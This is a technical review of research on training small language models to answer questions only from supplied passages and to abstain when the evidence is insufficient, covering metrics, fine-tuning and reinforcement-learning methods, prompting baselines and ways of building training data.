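# Training small language models to answer only from supplied evidence and to abstain when it is insufficient

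## The task and the training methods in brief

A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. In context question answering, the model receives a question and some passages and has to answer from those passages alone. If the passages do not settle the question, the model should abstain, which means replying briefly that the evidence is insufficient. Some papers call this a refusal. This report covers small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most experiments on this task use models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

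In one training example from *OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026), the model must name the unit that the main character of the series featuring Karen Hayes belongs to. One passage describes Hayes as a character in the television series *24*, and another describes Jack Bauer as the lead of *24* and a member of the Counter Terrorist Unit. The model needs both passages to reach the correct output, "Counter Terrorist Unit". A further passage, about a character in *Law & Order*, is a distractor, meaning that it resembles the subject of the question but does not help to answer it.

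Without the passage about Bauer, the remaining text only identifies the series, so the model should output "Not enough information", the phrase that Savkin and colleagues train their models to write. The output should be the same if the Hayes passage is removed instead, because nothing then connects Hayes with *24*. This second case is probably harder to get right, because the words "Counter Terrorist Unit" are still in the context and a model can produce them by guessing or by drawing on its parametric knowledge, which is what it retains from training. That answer would be true but unsupported. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count a lucky guess of this kind as an error unless the model adds a warning that the evidence is missing.

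Contexts with partial evidence are a harder test of abstention than contexts with none. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that omit a fact with pages that give only the broad category of the answer, for instance that a drug treats pneumonia but not which type. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page omitted the fact and on 55.3% when it gave only the category. Abstention fell by similar amounts in the two other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a question requires two linked passages and one is missing, the gap is of a different kind, but the remaining passage also looks like progress toward an answer.

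### What counts as sufficient, and what counts as faithful

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer exists that is plausible given the information in the context. The definition needs no answer key, so it also applies to a live system where nobody knows the answer yet. An answer can combine facts from the context but can't assume a link between them that the context doesn't support. For example, the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish that Bob was born there. The context would establish this if it also included the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

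General knowledge is harder to keep out. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Joren and colleagues accept the context as sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, but that inference depends on knowing that no train runs from Texas to France. A workable boundary is to let the model use general knowledge to interpret the passages, but not to add further facts about the subject of the question.

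*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) instead defines a context's sufficiency as the probability that a particular model answers correctly given that context, so the model's stored knowledge counts in full. Without the Bauer passage, the evidence could be sufficient for a model that has memorized the plot of *24* but not for one that hasn't. This measure suits a system deciding whether to search for more material, but it doesn't show users whether the documents support the answer. The context-only definition fits better here because that support is the point of the task.

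A context can be sufficient to answer a question even if it is false. Savkin and colleagues illustrate this with a passage stating that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president in 2022, followed by a question about who the first US president is. "Charles de Gaulle" is the faithful answer because it follows from the passage. "George Washington" is truthful but ignores the passage. "Donald Trump" is a hallucination, supported by neither the passage nor the facts. In their demonstration, a 70-billion-parameter model and their own 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the faithful answer, an 8-billion-parameter model gave the truthful one, and a 1-billion-parameter model gave the hallucination.

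Training for the answer "de Gaulle" makes sense because a model has no internal way to identify which of its stored facts are out of date, and the documents people supply are often newer or more specific than anything in its training data. A planted falsehood also shows whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, which nobody can see when the two agree. The ordering by size in the demonstration is not necessarily a general rule. In the larger test in the same paper, memorized answers made up 9.0% of all answers that matched either memory or the altered text for Qwen3-0.6B and 11.5% for Qwen3-32B, both without extended reasoning.

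### Counting the outcomes

When the evidence is sufficient, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, which is called over-abstention. When the evidence is insufficient, it should abstain but may give an unsupported answer instead. In an invented example, a model receives 100 questions, 60 with sufficient evidence and 40 without.

| Evidence | Output | Questions | Right output? |
|---|---|---|---|
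| Sufficient | Correct answer | 42 | Yes |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 8 | No |
| Sufficient | Over-abstention | 10 | No |
| Insufficient | Abstention | 30 | Yes |
| Insufficient | Unsupported answer | 10 | No |

The model produces the right output 72 times. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60% (42 + 8 + 10), and 70% of its answers are both correct and supported. If 4 of the 10 unsupported answers happen to be true, a scorer who only compares answers with the facts will report 46 correct out of 60 and won't notice that those 4 lack support.

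Each of these numbers can mislead on its own. A model that always abstains gets all 40 of the insufficient cases right but is useless. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates. Here, that is the average of 42/60 and 30/40, or 72.5%, compared with 50% for the model that always abstains. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, report over-abstention separately, which would be 10/60, or about 17%, here. This is useful because training that increases correct abstentions often reduces correct answers as well.

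### Why use a small model

Rajapakse and de Rijke say some organizations cannot use the largest models because of limited computing budgets, privacy requirements and regulation. *Second Guess* (2026) adds the case of phones and other local devices, where delay and privacy rule out sending each question to a remote server. A hospital, for example, could run a small model on its own machines and keep patient records there. Training is also affordable. Savkin and colleagues trained their 0.6-billion-parameter model in 17 hours and their 1.7-billion-parameter model in 28, each on eight data-center GPUs.

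The idea behind this is that documents supply the facts and the model supplies the reasoning. A large model uses much of its capacity to store facts, but a model that receives them in documents needs to store fewer. It still has to find the relevant sentences, combine them, and detect when a link between them is missing. An organization can then update its documents without retraining the model.

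Small models are also worse at the reasoning this task requires. Joren and colleagues found that larger models such as GPT-4o did well when the context was sufficient, while the smaller Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often hallucinated or abstained even then. *Second Guess* cites evidence that smaller models are also more overconfident. The case for small models therefore depends on whether training can give them skills they lack by default.

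### How the passages arrive and how the training works

The passages usually come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the few passages in a document collection that best match the question and places them in the model's input before it answers. The search can fail to find enough evidence. Joren and colleagues used a large model to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, after checking that it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 cases. It labeled 55.4% of their examples from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, as insufficient. Insufficient evidence is therefore likely to be routine in deployed systems. Most of the training research takes the retrieved passages as given.

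Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example responses. The trainer collects prompts, each paired with the response a good model would give, and adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns higher probability to each token of that response. In *OCC-RAG*, the prompt holds the question and passages, and only the response tokens count toward the error that training reduces, so the model learns to write answers rather than passages. For the Hayes question, the target response is a short chain of reasoning ending in "Counter Terrorist Unit"; with a passage removed, it ends in "Not enough information". Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes fine-tuning as the stage that teaches format and lays the base for following instructions. This stage shows the model only good responses and does not mark its typical mistakes as wrong.

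Preference training adds the bad example. Each training item has one prompt and two responses, one preferred and one rejected. With the Bauer passage missing, the preferred response abstains and the rejected one names the unit; with both passages present, the preference reverses. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score responses and then used reinforcement learning to raise the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a trainer can skip both steps and minimize one formula, known as the DPO loss:

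$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model currently gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from that copy, and a larger value keeps it closer. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, it can fall even while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

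Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. In the simplest version, the teacher writes responses and the student learns them by supervised fine-tuning. A known flaw is that the student learns to continue text the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token. Lambert gives the signal as the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student starts to name a unit when the passage is missing, and the teacher gives that word a lower probability than the student does, the signal is negative at that word. The method often requires both models to split text into the same tokens. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language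 Models* (2026) also describes a variant without a larger teacher, in which a copy of the student receives extra information, such as the solution, and guides the version that lacks it.

Reinforcement learning gives the model no target text. The model writes complete responses, called rollouts, a rule or another model assigns each a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. When answers can be checked, the rule can be as simple as 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. For abstention, the rule also needs a label for whether the evidence was sufficient, which usually comes from how the researchers built the example. Learning is driven by the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Rajapakse and de Rijke use for this task, trains an additional value model to predict the reward and compares the actual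 reward with the prediction. PPO also clips its updates. With their setting of 0.2, training stops adjusting a token's probability in the desired direction once it has moved 20% from its value when the model wrote the rollout.

Trainers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They then maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. The penalty is meant to keep training from damaging the model's general abilities, and its strength depends on $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, used 0.04. Suppose a starting model writes one fixed abstention phrase in a tenth of its rollouts, and training raises that to all of them. The divergence over the whole response is the natural logarithm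 of 10, about 2.3, so the penalty is about 0.09 reward points, which is small compared with a reward of 1. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out, and Zhao and colleagues also omit it on this task.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes PPO's value model, typically a network about as large as the model in training. The trainer samples several rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

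$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Take four rollouts for the Hayes question with both passages present, and suppose the trainer pays 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. One rollout is correct, one abstains and two are wrong. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.415.

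| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.625 | 1.51 |
| Abstention | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |

The abstention's reward is above the group's low average, so its advantage is positive and training makes it more likely, even though the evidence was sufficient and abstaining was a mistake. If the other three rollouts had all been correct, the same abstention with the same reward would have had an advantage of −1.73. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves some of the time, for example 20 to 80%.

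Dividing by the standard deviation is contested because it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all rollouts earn the same reward. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question. With rewards of 1 and 0, a single success among 64 has an advantage of 7.9, while each success has an advantage of 1.0 when half succeed. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.98 and 0.5. Some researchers drop the division to remove this bias, but Lambert notes that a rare success on a hard question may be what the model most needs to learn from. For a model that almost never abstains, the first correct abstention is such a success.

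## How models behave when they are only told to abstain

The easiest way to get a model to abstain is to add a sentence to the prompt telling it to answer only from the passages and to give a fixed reply if they don't contain the answer. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, so the results are the baseline that a training method has to beat. How well prompting works depends heavily on what is wrong with the evidence.

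### Missing evidence

Rajapakse and de Rijke tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from two biomedical datasets, BioASQ and PubMedQA, and two datasets that require several facts per question, BeerQA and StrategyQA. To remove the evidence, they replaced every relevant passage with distractors from a keyword search. The correct output was then "NO-RES", which counted only if it appeared between the required answer tags. They averaged the scores over three prompts.

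| Model | BioASQ | BeerQA | PubMedQA | StrategyQA | Average, evidence removed | Average, evidence present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The first five columns of numbers show how often the models abstained correctly, and the last shows how often they answered correctly when they had the relevant passages. Qwen's four scores average 0.80, so either the published average of 0.75 or one of the scores is probably a misprint. No model was reliable across datasets. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 70% of the StrategyQA questions but only 31% of the BioASQ ones.

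Averaging the last two columns gives each model's balanced accuracy, which ranges from 47% for Gemma to 58% for Qwen, compared with 50% for a model that always abstains. Rajapakse and de Rijke report over-abstention only for Llama. When the evidence was present, most of Llama's errors were wrong answers or answers in the wrong format. It wrongly abstained on 9.9% of those questions, and on 17.0% when distractors accompanied the relevant passages.

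*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) found far better abstention in three models of similar size that had not been trained to abstain: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The questions came from Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough to answer, and HotpotQA, where two are needed. When the only context was five distractors and the prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions. Without that instruction they still answered fewer than 4%, except for Phi on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7%. However, the output format in every prompt offered "abstain" as an option, so these results don't quite show how the models behave without any cue to abstain.

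That format probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Setiawan forced each reply into a fixed structure that made the model choose between "answer" and "abstain" before writing anything else. Rajapakse and de Rijke let the model write freely and then looked for an exact string. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since their largest model had the lowest average. Question type may explain some of it, because three of their datasets include yes/no questions, which invite guessing, but scores on BeerQA, which has none, were still only 0.66 to 0.80. If format matters this much, some of a trained model's improvement over a prompted one may come from learning to write the abstention phrase in the right place.

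Prompted models do much worse when they also have to say what is wrong with the question or passage. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) rewrote answerable questions and passages to introduce six kinds of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. An abstention counted as correct only if the model also chose the right code from a set of six. On questions with a single passage, accuracy for the OLMo 2 models rose from 5.1% at 1 billion parameters to 19.3% at 32 billion. Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion.

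These figures understate how often the models abstained, since an abstention with the wrong code counts as a failure. Missing information was the easiest defect for the models to identify, and they often used its code for the others. They could almost never identify the wrong level of detail, such as when a question asks about a city's average income but the passage only gives two people's salaries.

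### Evidence that comes close

Search results usually discuss the subject of a question even when they don't answer it. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is closely related but insufficient. They report that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model they tested answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient context.

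Joren and colleagues found that larger models also abstain less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. To separate these cases from the rest, the researchers used their automatic rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro with written instructions and one worked example. The rater matched human labels in 93% of cases, compared with 81% for simply checking whether the known answer appeared in the passages.

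When the rater judged the context insufficient, the models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. They also answered correctly in 35–62% of these cases, sometimes from memory and sometimes by guessing between two options. These correct answers are unsupported by the context-only standard, but Joren and colleagues treat them as worth keeping, so they combined the rater's label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%.

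*CLADE* measured how much less often models abstain when a page comes close to the answer without giving it. Models were asked which disease a drug treats, or which disease rules out its use, and chose from five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". On average across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a page about the drug that mentioned neither the correct disease nor its category raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page, while a page that gave only the category raised it by 14.7 points. Precision, the share of given answers that were correct, was 83.7–95.0% with pages that named the disease and 45.5–59.4% with pages that named only its category.

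For moxifloxacin, the page said that the drug treats pneumonia and the recorded answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models in the study picked a different pneumonia, one of them with a probability of 1.00, and none abstained. (Some picked Legionnaires' disease, which the drug does treat although the database omits it, so the scoring is a little harsh.)

Qwen2.5-7B abstained much less with category-only pages than with silent ones, but the two groups contained different questions. Without any page, it already abstained on 32.1% of the questions in the category-only group and 59.4% of those in the silent group. Adding the pages raised abstention by about the same amount in both groups.

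A second experiment avoids this problem by editing the pages for 130 questions. One version replaced the name of the disease with its category, and another deleted the sentences that named it. Across the three models, abstention was 17.4 points lower when the category remained. Qwen abstained 43.8% of the time with the category and 70.0% without it. The category name therefore makes models answer more often. The effect was larger, at 27.7 points, for questions about which species eat, infect or pollinate which others.

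An instruction aimed at this mistake hardly helped. It told the models to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the passage named only a broad category of diseases. Abstention rose by 15.2 points with category-only pages, but it also rose by 14.0 points with silent pages and by 9.1 points with pages that named the disease, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. The instruction reduced the models' overall willingness to answer without teaching them to recognize a category-only page. OLMo 2 became more cautious with every kind of page, while Granite 3.1 barely changed.

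In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), four larger models, each with 30 billion parameters or more, also abstained less often with partial evidence than with passages that were on topic but not evidence for the answer. Gemma 4 31B, for example, abstained 42.6% of the time with partial evidence and 57.8% with the on-topic passages. Most of the prompts also suggested a wrong answer, so the difference between the two conditions is informative but the abstention rates themselves are not.

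A passage can also give the right kind of fact for the wrong year, place or person. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions around such passages. One question, for example, is about California's minimum wage in 2015, and its passage gives the figure for 2016. They tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each on questions it had answered correctly without a passage. When given the passage and no advice on how to use it, the models switched to the wrong value in 29.3% of cases and abstained in 12.2%.

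In this case an instruction had a much larger effect. It required the models to use only passages that apply to the question, to leave out outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable passages were missing or in conflict. Abstention rose to 77.9%, and the rate of wrong values fell to 15.1%. But the instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the only passage was the right one.

Models may make some of the remaining errors even when they notice the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked separately whether an out-of-scope passage applied to the question, the models correctly rejected it 62.4% of the time. They still chose the passage's value on 20.3% of the questions where they had rejected it.

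### Passages that are false

Setiawan also tested what happens when a passage supports a wrong answer. The test asked the same questions in four conditions, always with five passages:

- only passages that contain the answer;
- three of these and two distractors;
- five distractors;
- one altered passage and four distractors.

For the altered passage, a program replaced the answer with something of the same type. In a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Only abstention was scored as correct for an altered passage.

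The test compared five policies. Three used a single prompt: one without advice on abstaining, one with an explicit instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, and one that also asked the model to reason first about whether it was sufficient. The other two kept the explicit instruction and added a check against the model's memory, in which the model answered the question again without passages. If the model was confident in this second answer, one policy abstained when it differed from the first answer, and the other abstained when a separate model found that any passage contradicted it.

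| Policy | Answered with an altered passage | Answered with full evidence | Over-abstention with two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Instruction and reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Comparison of two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly when given full evidence and the instruction to abstain. With that instruction, models almost never answered when evidence was missing, but they still answered 41.6% of the time when a passage was false. The rate for Llama reached 74.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 27.9% on HotpotQA, perhaps because a changed name in HotpotQA often breaks the link between two passages. Having the model reason about whether the evidence was sufficient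 made little difference. Having it check the evidence against its memory lowered the rate, but also lost about half of the answers that it would otherwise have got right.

It's debatable how many of the 41.6% are mistakes. By Joren and colleagues' definition, the altered context is sufficient and "Anne Archer" is the faithful answer. Under the explicit instruction, 63% of the answers repeated the planted name and 3% gave the real one. The remaining third matched neither name and were errors by any standard.

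Whether a model should follow an altered passage depends on the goal of training, which is disputed. In this experiment, the models also had limited ability to detect the alteration. None of the other four passages contained the answer, so the models could detect the change only from memory, and without passages they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly.

A false passage is easier to detect when a true one is shown with it. Wang and colleagues gave models both and found that they chose the false value in 3.9% of cases when the true passage came first and in 38.1% when the false one did. Instructing the models to abstain when passages conflict raised abstention from 1.7% to 44.5%, so they still chose one of the two values more than half the time.

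### Questions that the documents cover in part

People often ask several things at once, and the right reply may have to answer some of them and abstain on the rest. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran a pilot with 30 cases, each with a three-part question. In one, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether it covers their family. One version of the reference material confirms that the surcharge applies and that family members have the same entitlement as the main applicant, but omits what that entitlement is. A reader could easily assume from this that healthcare is free for everyone.

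When the prompt only supplied the material, Llama 3.1 8B made an unsupported claim on 90% of the parts of questions that the material didn't cover. Adding one sentence, which told it to answer only from the material and to point out any part that the material didn't cover, cut this to 6%. The same addition cut the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, from 71% to zero. It also made Llama withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover, up from 1%.

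Most of the remaining errors were exaggerations. For example, a reply gave 6.5 as the required language score, when the material gave it as the requirement for most programmes. Such exaggerations are hard to count. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Llama added an unsupported claim to 8% of the covered parts, but with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 the figure for the same replies was 19%. Mohammadi, who also wrote the cases, agreed with the two judges on 20 and 22 of 30 parts. Even a pilot of this size shows clearly that the added sentence had a large effect, but the rate of exaggeration remains uncertain.

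### What is left for training

When the evidence is missing entirely, training can add little for models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, as long as the output format makes them choose between answering and abstaining. Training can help more with smaller models and free-form replies. In those cases it has to improve their answers as well as raise abstention, because the prompted models in the tests by Rajapakse and de Rijke also got most questions wrong when given the evidence.

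Partial evidence is the more important case to train on. The model has to distinguish between contexts that share nearly all their words but differ in the one fact that settles the question, and general caution doesn't achieve that. The edited pages in *CLADE* suggest training on versions of the same page with the decisive fact present, blurred or removed. Passages about the wrong year or place could also work, as could pairs of passages that contradict each other.

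Abstaining when the only passage is false is a poor training target for a model that is supposed to answer only from its context, because it would reward the model for consulting its memory. Checking whether the passage is true belongs elsewhere in the system, for example in a second search. Questions that the evidence only partly answers do fit the task, but they need target replies that answer some parts and abstain on the rest, and a reward that scores each part separately. That reward will be noisy if judges can't agree on what counts as an exaggeration.

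Training does not automatically work better than a prompt. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. The models often gave more correct answers afterwards but still hallucinated more than they abstained, and in some versions Mistral 3 abstained more but gave fewer correct answers. Muhamed and colleagues found a more encouraging sign when they compared versions of OLMo 2 from before and after preference training. The later version abstained for the right reason more often at every size, and 3.4 times as often at 7 billion parameters.

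## Building examples with and without enough evidence

Most question-answering datasets pair each question with passages that answer it, so they contain no examples where the model should abstain. Trainers create these examples by keeping the question, changing the passages and replacing the target answer with an abstention. How they change the passages affects which cues the model learns to use.

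### Random passages

The simplest method is to split the questions into two groups at random. Questions in one group have only their supporting passages in the context. Questions in the other group get random passages, and the target reply becomes an abstention.

If the question about which unit the main character of Karen Hayes's series belongs to is paired with passages on a Norwegian lake and a racing driver, the model can abstain correctly just by noticing that they have nothing to do with television. It never has to judge whether a passage about *24* answers the question. The answerable examples make this worse because they contain only supporting passages, so the model learns to treat any passage on the right subject as a sign that it should answer.

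Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, measured how much more easily models abstain when the passages they receive are random. They took 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, removed the supporting passages, and gave four models with 14 to 744 billion parameters ten other passages from the same legal manual. The models abstained correctly in 95.0% of cases when the passages were random, but in only 74.0% when a keyword search had picked them, and in 73.8% and 76.8% with two searches that compare meaning. Training examples with random passages would therefore teach models this large little about when to abstain.

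Distractors also make models abstain when they shouldn't. With only the supporting passage, the same four models attempted an answer in 81.2% of cases. Adding nine distractors from a search program lowered this to 70.2–75.0%, depending on the program. The share of fully correct answers fell from 67.2% to 54.5–61.8%, so most of the loss came from abstentions.

If the answerable examples in training never contain distractors, the model may learn to abstain whenever it sees one, which is a reason to include distractors in answerable examples too. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes doing this in reinforcement learning by adding irrelevant or weakly related passages to sufficient evidence. The model earns its reward just by abstaining when evidence is insufficient, but it has to both decide to answer and answer correctly when evidence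 is sufficient.

It is less clear whether related passages make better training material than easy ones. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activations whether a passage answers a question. In one version of the training data, each unanswerable question came with a related passage, such as a passage about the Eastern Bloc for a question about the Western Bloc. In the other version, the context for these questions was empty.

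The test used new examples from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions written by people, and measured how often each classifier scored an answerable example higher than an unanswerable one. For Qwen2.5-7B this was 94.7% with related passages in training and 92.3% without, and for Gemma 2 9B it was 93.4% and 90.4%. The easy examples therefore made the ranking somewhat worse, which moving the classifier's cutoff can't fix. But for some other classifiers and layers, training without related passages gave the better ranking, and the language models themselves were not trained.

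*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found no such advantage for questions about images. Training with random mismatched images suppressed unsupported answers as effectively as training with closely related ones, although the related images were associated with higher accuracy on real images. These results come from a single training run on one model. The best evidence for text comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on both the simple split and more carefully constructed examples.

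### Search results with the support forced in or stripped out

Zhao and colleagues start from datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages. They build the training contexts in five steps:

1. Five retrievers (programs that select passages) each choose five passages for every question. One matches keywords, one compares meaning, one compares meaning and then re-ranks the results, one chooses at random, and one is given the marked passages.
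2. For each retriever, a random split assigns half of the questions to a sufficient group and half to an insufficient group.
3. In the sufficient group, any supporting passage that the retriever missed replaces the lowest-ranked result.
4. In the insufficient group, distractors replace every supporting passage.
5. The trainers merge the five sets and delete duplicates with the same question and the same passages.

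Each retriever has its own random split, so the same question can require an answer with one set of passages and an abstention with another. The model therefore can't learn the right reply from the question alone, or from the number of passages, which is always five. Steps 3 and 4 are also needed to balance the data, since a good retriever usually finds supporting evidence and would otherwise produce mostly answerable examples.

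The researchers compared this construction with simpler ones on 500 questions from HotpotQA, 296 with the evidence present and 204 without it.

| Training data | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Evidence overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple split | 91.2% | 59.8% | 45.4 |
| One retriever only | 89.5% | 62.3% | 59.7 |
| Search results left unchanged | 92.2% | 67.2% | 62.6 |
| Full construction | 91.6% | 66.2% | 70.4 |

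The last column shows, from 0 to 100, how closely the sentences the model quoted as evidence matched the marked ones. The simple split did worst on this measure, probably because its answerable examples never require the model to find the support among distractors. The difference in abstentions was smaller. The full construction produced 13 more correct abstentions than the simple split and one more correct answer. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

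Leaving the search results unchanged worked slightly better in this test, but the test used one of the retrievers from training. With a retriever the model had not encountered, the full construction gave 64.7% correct abstentions and 93.3% correct answers, compared with 62.3% and 90.0% for the unchanged results. Forcing the supporting evidence in or out seems to help mainly when the retriever changes, which is likely in real use.

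This construction has two limits. First, it needs datasets with marked evidence, which most organizations don't have for their own documents. Second, when a question depends on two passages, step 4 removes both, so the model trains on contexts that are related to the question but contain none of the marked evidence. The training examples include only one of the two passages by accident, although partial evidence is where prompted models most need improvement.

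### Questions written by a large model

Savkin and colleagues generate their questions, which lets them build about 3.25 million examples. For questions that need one passage, a program splits Wikipedia pages into paragraphs, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, writes ten short questions with answers for each paragraph. To find distractors, the program fetches up to 1,000 pages linked from the original page. From these, it keeps the 20 paragraphs with the highest TF-IDF similarity, a measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones. A language model then filters out faulty questions and answers.

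This procedure works less well for questions that combine several facts. Many paragraphs have no link to a second fact, and the model that writes a complex question may get its answer wrong. Savkin and colleagues therefore first extract a knowledge graph, a network of facts, from passages in the MuSiQue training data. For example, the graph could connect Karen Hayes to *24*, *24* to Jack Bauer, and Bauer to the Counter Terrorist Unit. A program selects a path of a chosen shape, which controls how many facts the question combines. gpt-oss-120B then turns the path into a question whose answer is the end of the path, so the answer is known before the model writes the question.

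One method creates abstention examples by removing some of the supporting text and giving the rest to a DeBERTa model, a small reader that answers by copying words from a passage. If its answer no longer matches the original one, the example becomes an abstention. The idea is that a good reader fails because a critical fact is missing. Unlike the construction by Zhao and colleagues, this method deliberately leaves some related evidence in place.

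### Four levels of evidence for one question

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, build four contexts for every question and arrange them in a chain:

- The *unrelated* context has no support for the answer, or only a weak connection to the question.
- The *partial* context mentions the right subject but lacks a necessary fact.
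- The *just sufficient* context contains everything needed for the answer.
- The *redundant* context adds further support or harmless distractors.

The model should abstain for the unrelated and partial contexts and give the same answer for the other two. Training can then target the exact point where the evidence becomes sufficient. The 2,400 chains come from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with 800 questions from each. Each chain has four contexts, so there are 9,600 examples.

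An automatic filter rejects a chain if the unrelated or partial context gives away the answer, if the just sufficient context doesn't support it, or if the redundant context changes it. A chain with even one wrong level teaches the model to start answering too early or too late. Nobody checked the surviving chains by hand, and Sato and colleagues say human verification would make the results more reliable. The contexts are also limited to 1,400 characters, or a little over 200 words, which leaves much less room for distractors than there is in a typical set of search results.

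### The same question in each construction

The Karen Hayes question shows how much the constructions differ. The Hayes passage identifies the series as *24*, and the Bauer passage identifies the lead character and the unit.

| Construction | Contexts that call for abstention | Contexts that call for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | Passages about a lake and a racing driver | The Hayes and Bauer passages alone |
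| Zhao and colleagues | Five passages, without Hayes or Bauer | Five passages, including Hayes and Bauer |
| Savkin and colleagues | The Hayes passage, if the reader then fails to name the unit | The Hayes and Bauer passages with similar distractors |
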